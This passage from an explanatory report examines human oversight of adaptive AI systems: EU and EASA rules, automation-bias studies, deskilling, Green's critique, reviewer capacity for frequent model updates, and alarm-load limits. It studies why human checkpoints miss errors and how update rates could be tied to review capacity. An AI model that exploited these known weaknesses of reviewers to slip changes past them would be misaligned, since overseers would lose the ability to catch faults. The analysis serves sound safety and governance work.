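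The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter about learning in flight. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers only models that developers train and freeze before approval. An operator can collect data in flight, and a manufacturer can use the data to train a new version on the ground, but that version needs approval as a change. The paper is guidance, not a statutory ban, and EASA has since begun to turn its approach into formal rules. Because the paper concerns machine learning, it doesn't settle how EASA would judge a hand-designed adaptation law with a single multiplier, like NASA's.

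| Rule | Speed of change | Extent of change | Documentation and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | No general limit | Only the changes in the authorised plan | Test protocol and impact assessment |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No limit | No limit | People must be able to override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | No limit | No fixed limit | Measures against harmful feedback loops |
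| AI Act, Article 43(4) | No limit | New assessment for substantial changes not determined in advance | List of predetermined changes |
| EASA concept paper | No learning in flight | None in flight | Approval of each new version |

Legal texts and guidance show what authorities require or consider prudent, not whether it works. The EU's high-risk duties cannot have prevented any harm before they apply. EASA's approach freezes the model so that it cannot drift in flight, but a frozen model can become unsafe if conditions change, and the concept paper does not measure which danger is greater. Researchers could compare recall and injury rates among devices with and without the FDA's plans. The comparison would need care, because manufacturers choose which devices to submit plans for and may well start with those whose changes are easiest to predict.

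## Studies of human checkpoints

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override and stop a high-risk system, but this helps only if they notice when to do so. Researchers have tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes, mostly with doctors and officials who judge one case at a time. The results apply less directly to someone who approves a new version of a controller, which may make millions of decisions.

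### Approving, watching and stopping

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three usual roles for human overseers: in the loop, approving each decision; on the loop, monitoring and stepping in when something looks wrong; and over the loop, setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. Because an adaptive controller also changes itself, people have to approve its changes before release, watch it in operation, and stop it or roll it back when necessary.

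To approve a change, a reviewer needs to know how the new version differs from the last approved one and how it performs on a measure closer to the goal than the proxy metric. For the office building, that might mean a trial week with humidity readings from the storerooms. The old version keeps running during the review, so the review can take days.

A person monitoring the system needs current readings, including at least one that the controller does not optimize. The monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, and it can't detect harm until the harm is measurable, which takes weeks for damp.

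Stopping the system requires a clear trigger, a switch that works and a safe version to return to. The time available depends on what is being controlled. The X-15-3 began to break up 17 seconds after its final oscillation started, whereas OpenAI was able to take about a day to roll back GPT-4o. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends setting alarm levels so that operators have time to respond before the plant's condition escalates. If harm occurs within seconds, an automatic switch is usually the only realistic choice.

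According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A weakness in any of these limits the whole checkpoint. If each condition is met 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the checkpoint prevents harm only about half the time.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People then miss problems that the machine did not flag (omission errors) or act on its wrong advice (commission errors). The AI Act mentions the bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

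In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

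*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the study's design strong but cautions against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The baseline was also reading with correct suggestions rather than unaided reading, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions give.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which ten readers judged the same 60 cases without a commercial AI tool and, six weeks later, with it. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze about 6 per cent less often on these cases. That small change can hardly explain the fall in detection, so they may have looked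 at many of the cancers and dismissed them.

When the tool wrongly flagged healthy cases, the readers overruled it and correctly cleared 39 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent unaided. The study was a small pilot, and the tool made wrong suggestions in 28 of the 60 cases, far more than a hospital would accept.

The result still shows why a second check may add less than it seems to. Suppose automated tests wrongly pass 10 of every 100 faulty updates, and human reviewers are as accurate as the mammogram readers. The reviewers would let through about three of those ten if they hadn't seen the test results, and about six if they had first seen that the updates passed. A company could ask reviewers to record their verdict before they see the A/B results, but this suggestion is inferred from mammography and hasn't been tested as a release procedure.

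Experience sometimes protects people from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that were not there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3 per cent of scans "unremarkable", down from 63.3 per cent without AI, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change. However, each group provided only 30 such readings per condition, and the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were quite susceptible.

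Results from a more accurate system look better when measured across all observations. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the developers of an AI model report a randomised crossover trial with pathologists. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists harmfully adopted its error in 12. That is 0.2 per cent of all observations but 10 per cent of those in which the AI was wrong. The first figure may matter most to a patient, but the second better measures how well the pathologists checked the AI.

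In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one, and they were equally likely to follow it in both cases. A biased rejection can look reasonable on its own, and the pattern may emerge only when somebody compares many decisions. A person watching an adaptive controller therefore needs totals for different groups as well as individual examples.

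### Whether skill fades with reliance

Relying on a machine may also weaken people's ability to work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 their four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648 (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

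A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they mainly search for growths. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest. This could be regression to the mean, since a more ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

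With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. Such software usually raises detection, so this suggests that the patients or the workload had changed too, although weaker skills could also have lowered detection in assisted examinations.

Three months is a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the software made the doctors less motivated and focused. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from another observational study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. The colonoscopy evidence makes loss of skill a plausible risk for human reviewers but does not establish it.

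### Green's critique and the hotline workers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some protect an official's discretion to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can reliably correct an algorithm, and that most evidence contradicts this. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges did overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release.

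In Green's view, an ineffective check can be worse than none because it makes a flawed system easier to adopt. Green cites a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court was concerned about errors and bias in the score, but the judges' discretion did not remove those flaws. Requiring human discretion also shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the employees who operate it. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

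The best reply is that people can notice harms that no metric covers. For example, some OpenAI testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o but were overruled. Because such stories are told in hindsight, they are weak evidence of how often people notice such harms.

Firmer evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff decide whether a call warrants an investigation, and from August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. A software fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares staff decisions with the scores the system should have shown. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose score was too low, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. They did less well with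 overestimates, investigating 57 per cent of the cases the system wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, although they could decline with a supervisor's approval.

The staff had heard the calls, could read the original records, and had done the same work before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these advantages helped, but their retrospective study could not test them separately. They counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the same model would have produced with correct data. The study therefore shows that staff often compensated for faulty inputs, not that they caught harms the model was never designed to predict.

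The staff apparently corrected individual cases without discovering the software fault behind them. Good human judgement can hide a system's faults unless someone collects the overrides and looks for a pattern.

Green would keep people involved. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the public would review that case. This is a form of approval before release. Green's critique concerns human judgement of individual decisions, so it does not show that careful approval of a whole system fails. But his warning about false reassurance applies to a company whose reviewers sign off versions they have no time to examine.

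### How many versions a person can review

Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer would produce about 34 versions in a week. If a proper review takes two working days, one full-time reviewer can complete 2.5 a week, and more than 31 versions go out unreviewed. If the reviewer instead divided a 40-hour week equally among all the versions, each would get about 71 minutes of review rather than 16 hours.

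The company could hire 14 reviewers to work in parallel, but each version would still wait two days, during which training could produce nine or ten more. This delay would defeat one purpose of the short cycle, which is to keep the training data fresh. If a single reviewer had to approve every update, the company would have to slow to one update about every 67 hours.

A distance limit offers a compromise. The controller can keep updating every five hours, provided that it stays within a distance d of the last version that a person approved. That reference changes only when a reviewer approves a new one. If reviewers complete R reviews a week, the approved version can move by at most

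R × d

in a week. With 2.5 reviews and a limit of 0.02 on total variation, the probability of any given behaviour can change by at most five percentage points a week. The rate limit then follows from what reviewers can examine. The reviewer must also check small groups of users, which such a limit does not protect.

Choosing which outputs to examine is difficult too. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They later proposed focusing on a subset, such as unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks. This saves time but can miss errors that look ordinary, so a reviewer should also check a random sample.

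Industrial plants faced a similar capacity problem with alarms. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) recommends an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console, because an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. About two alarms in ten minutes is suboptimal, and more than ten is an alarm flood. Since one alarm every ten minutes already fills the operator's time, the target is better understood as an upper limit than as a comfortable load. The guidance applies to large plants with central control rooms, and other industries need to adjust the figures.

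Actual alarm loads can be much higher than recommended. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares a recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power. It also describes the 1998 explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two people. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. The power industry's average was about 14 times the recommended load, close to the ratio of Composer's 34 versions to the 2.5 that one person could review.

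HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits an operator's response to a low-integrity safety alarm, even a manageable one, with reducing risk by a factor of at most ten. In effect, a designer has to allow for the response failing at least one time in ten.

### Which conditions researchers have tested

Reviewers seem most likely to help if they can block a release, use measures independent of the optimised metric, make few decisions and practise regularly. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

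| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Power to block | Recommended. Studies of judges show that the power alone does not ensure good decisions |
| Independent measures | Indirect field evidence from the hotline, where researchers could not isolate the effect |
| Few decisions | Recommended in alarm guidance, which draws on industrial practice |
| Regular practice | Recommended. Its effect on release reviewers is untested |

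The case for giving reviewers few decisions rests mainly on a calculation of how much time they have. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds that the evidence is inconclusive on whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and that results may depend on the task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when a machine's output is harder to verify. That is a particular concern for model updates, which can take days to check.

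Reviewers also need more than occasional work without the machine to keep their skills. The Polish doctors still performed some examinations without the software, but their detection rate fell anyway. Practice might work better if reviewers also learned which faults they had missed, but the colonoscopy study did not test this.

Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that holding people accountable reduces the bias. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch also recommends accountability, along with showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. His mammography experiment did not test these measures.

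A company could measure its own checkpoint by adding versions with known faults to the review queue, without releasing them, and counting how many the reviewers catch. A small test would leave considerable uncertainty. Reviewers who caught all 20 planted faults could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of similar faults, at the 95 per cent confidence level.
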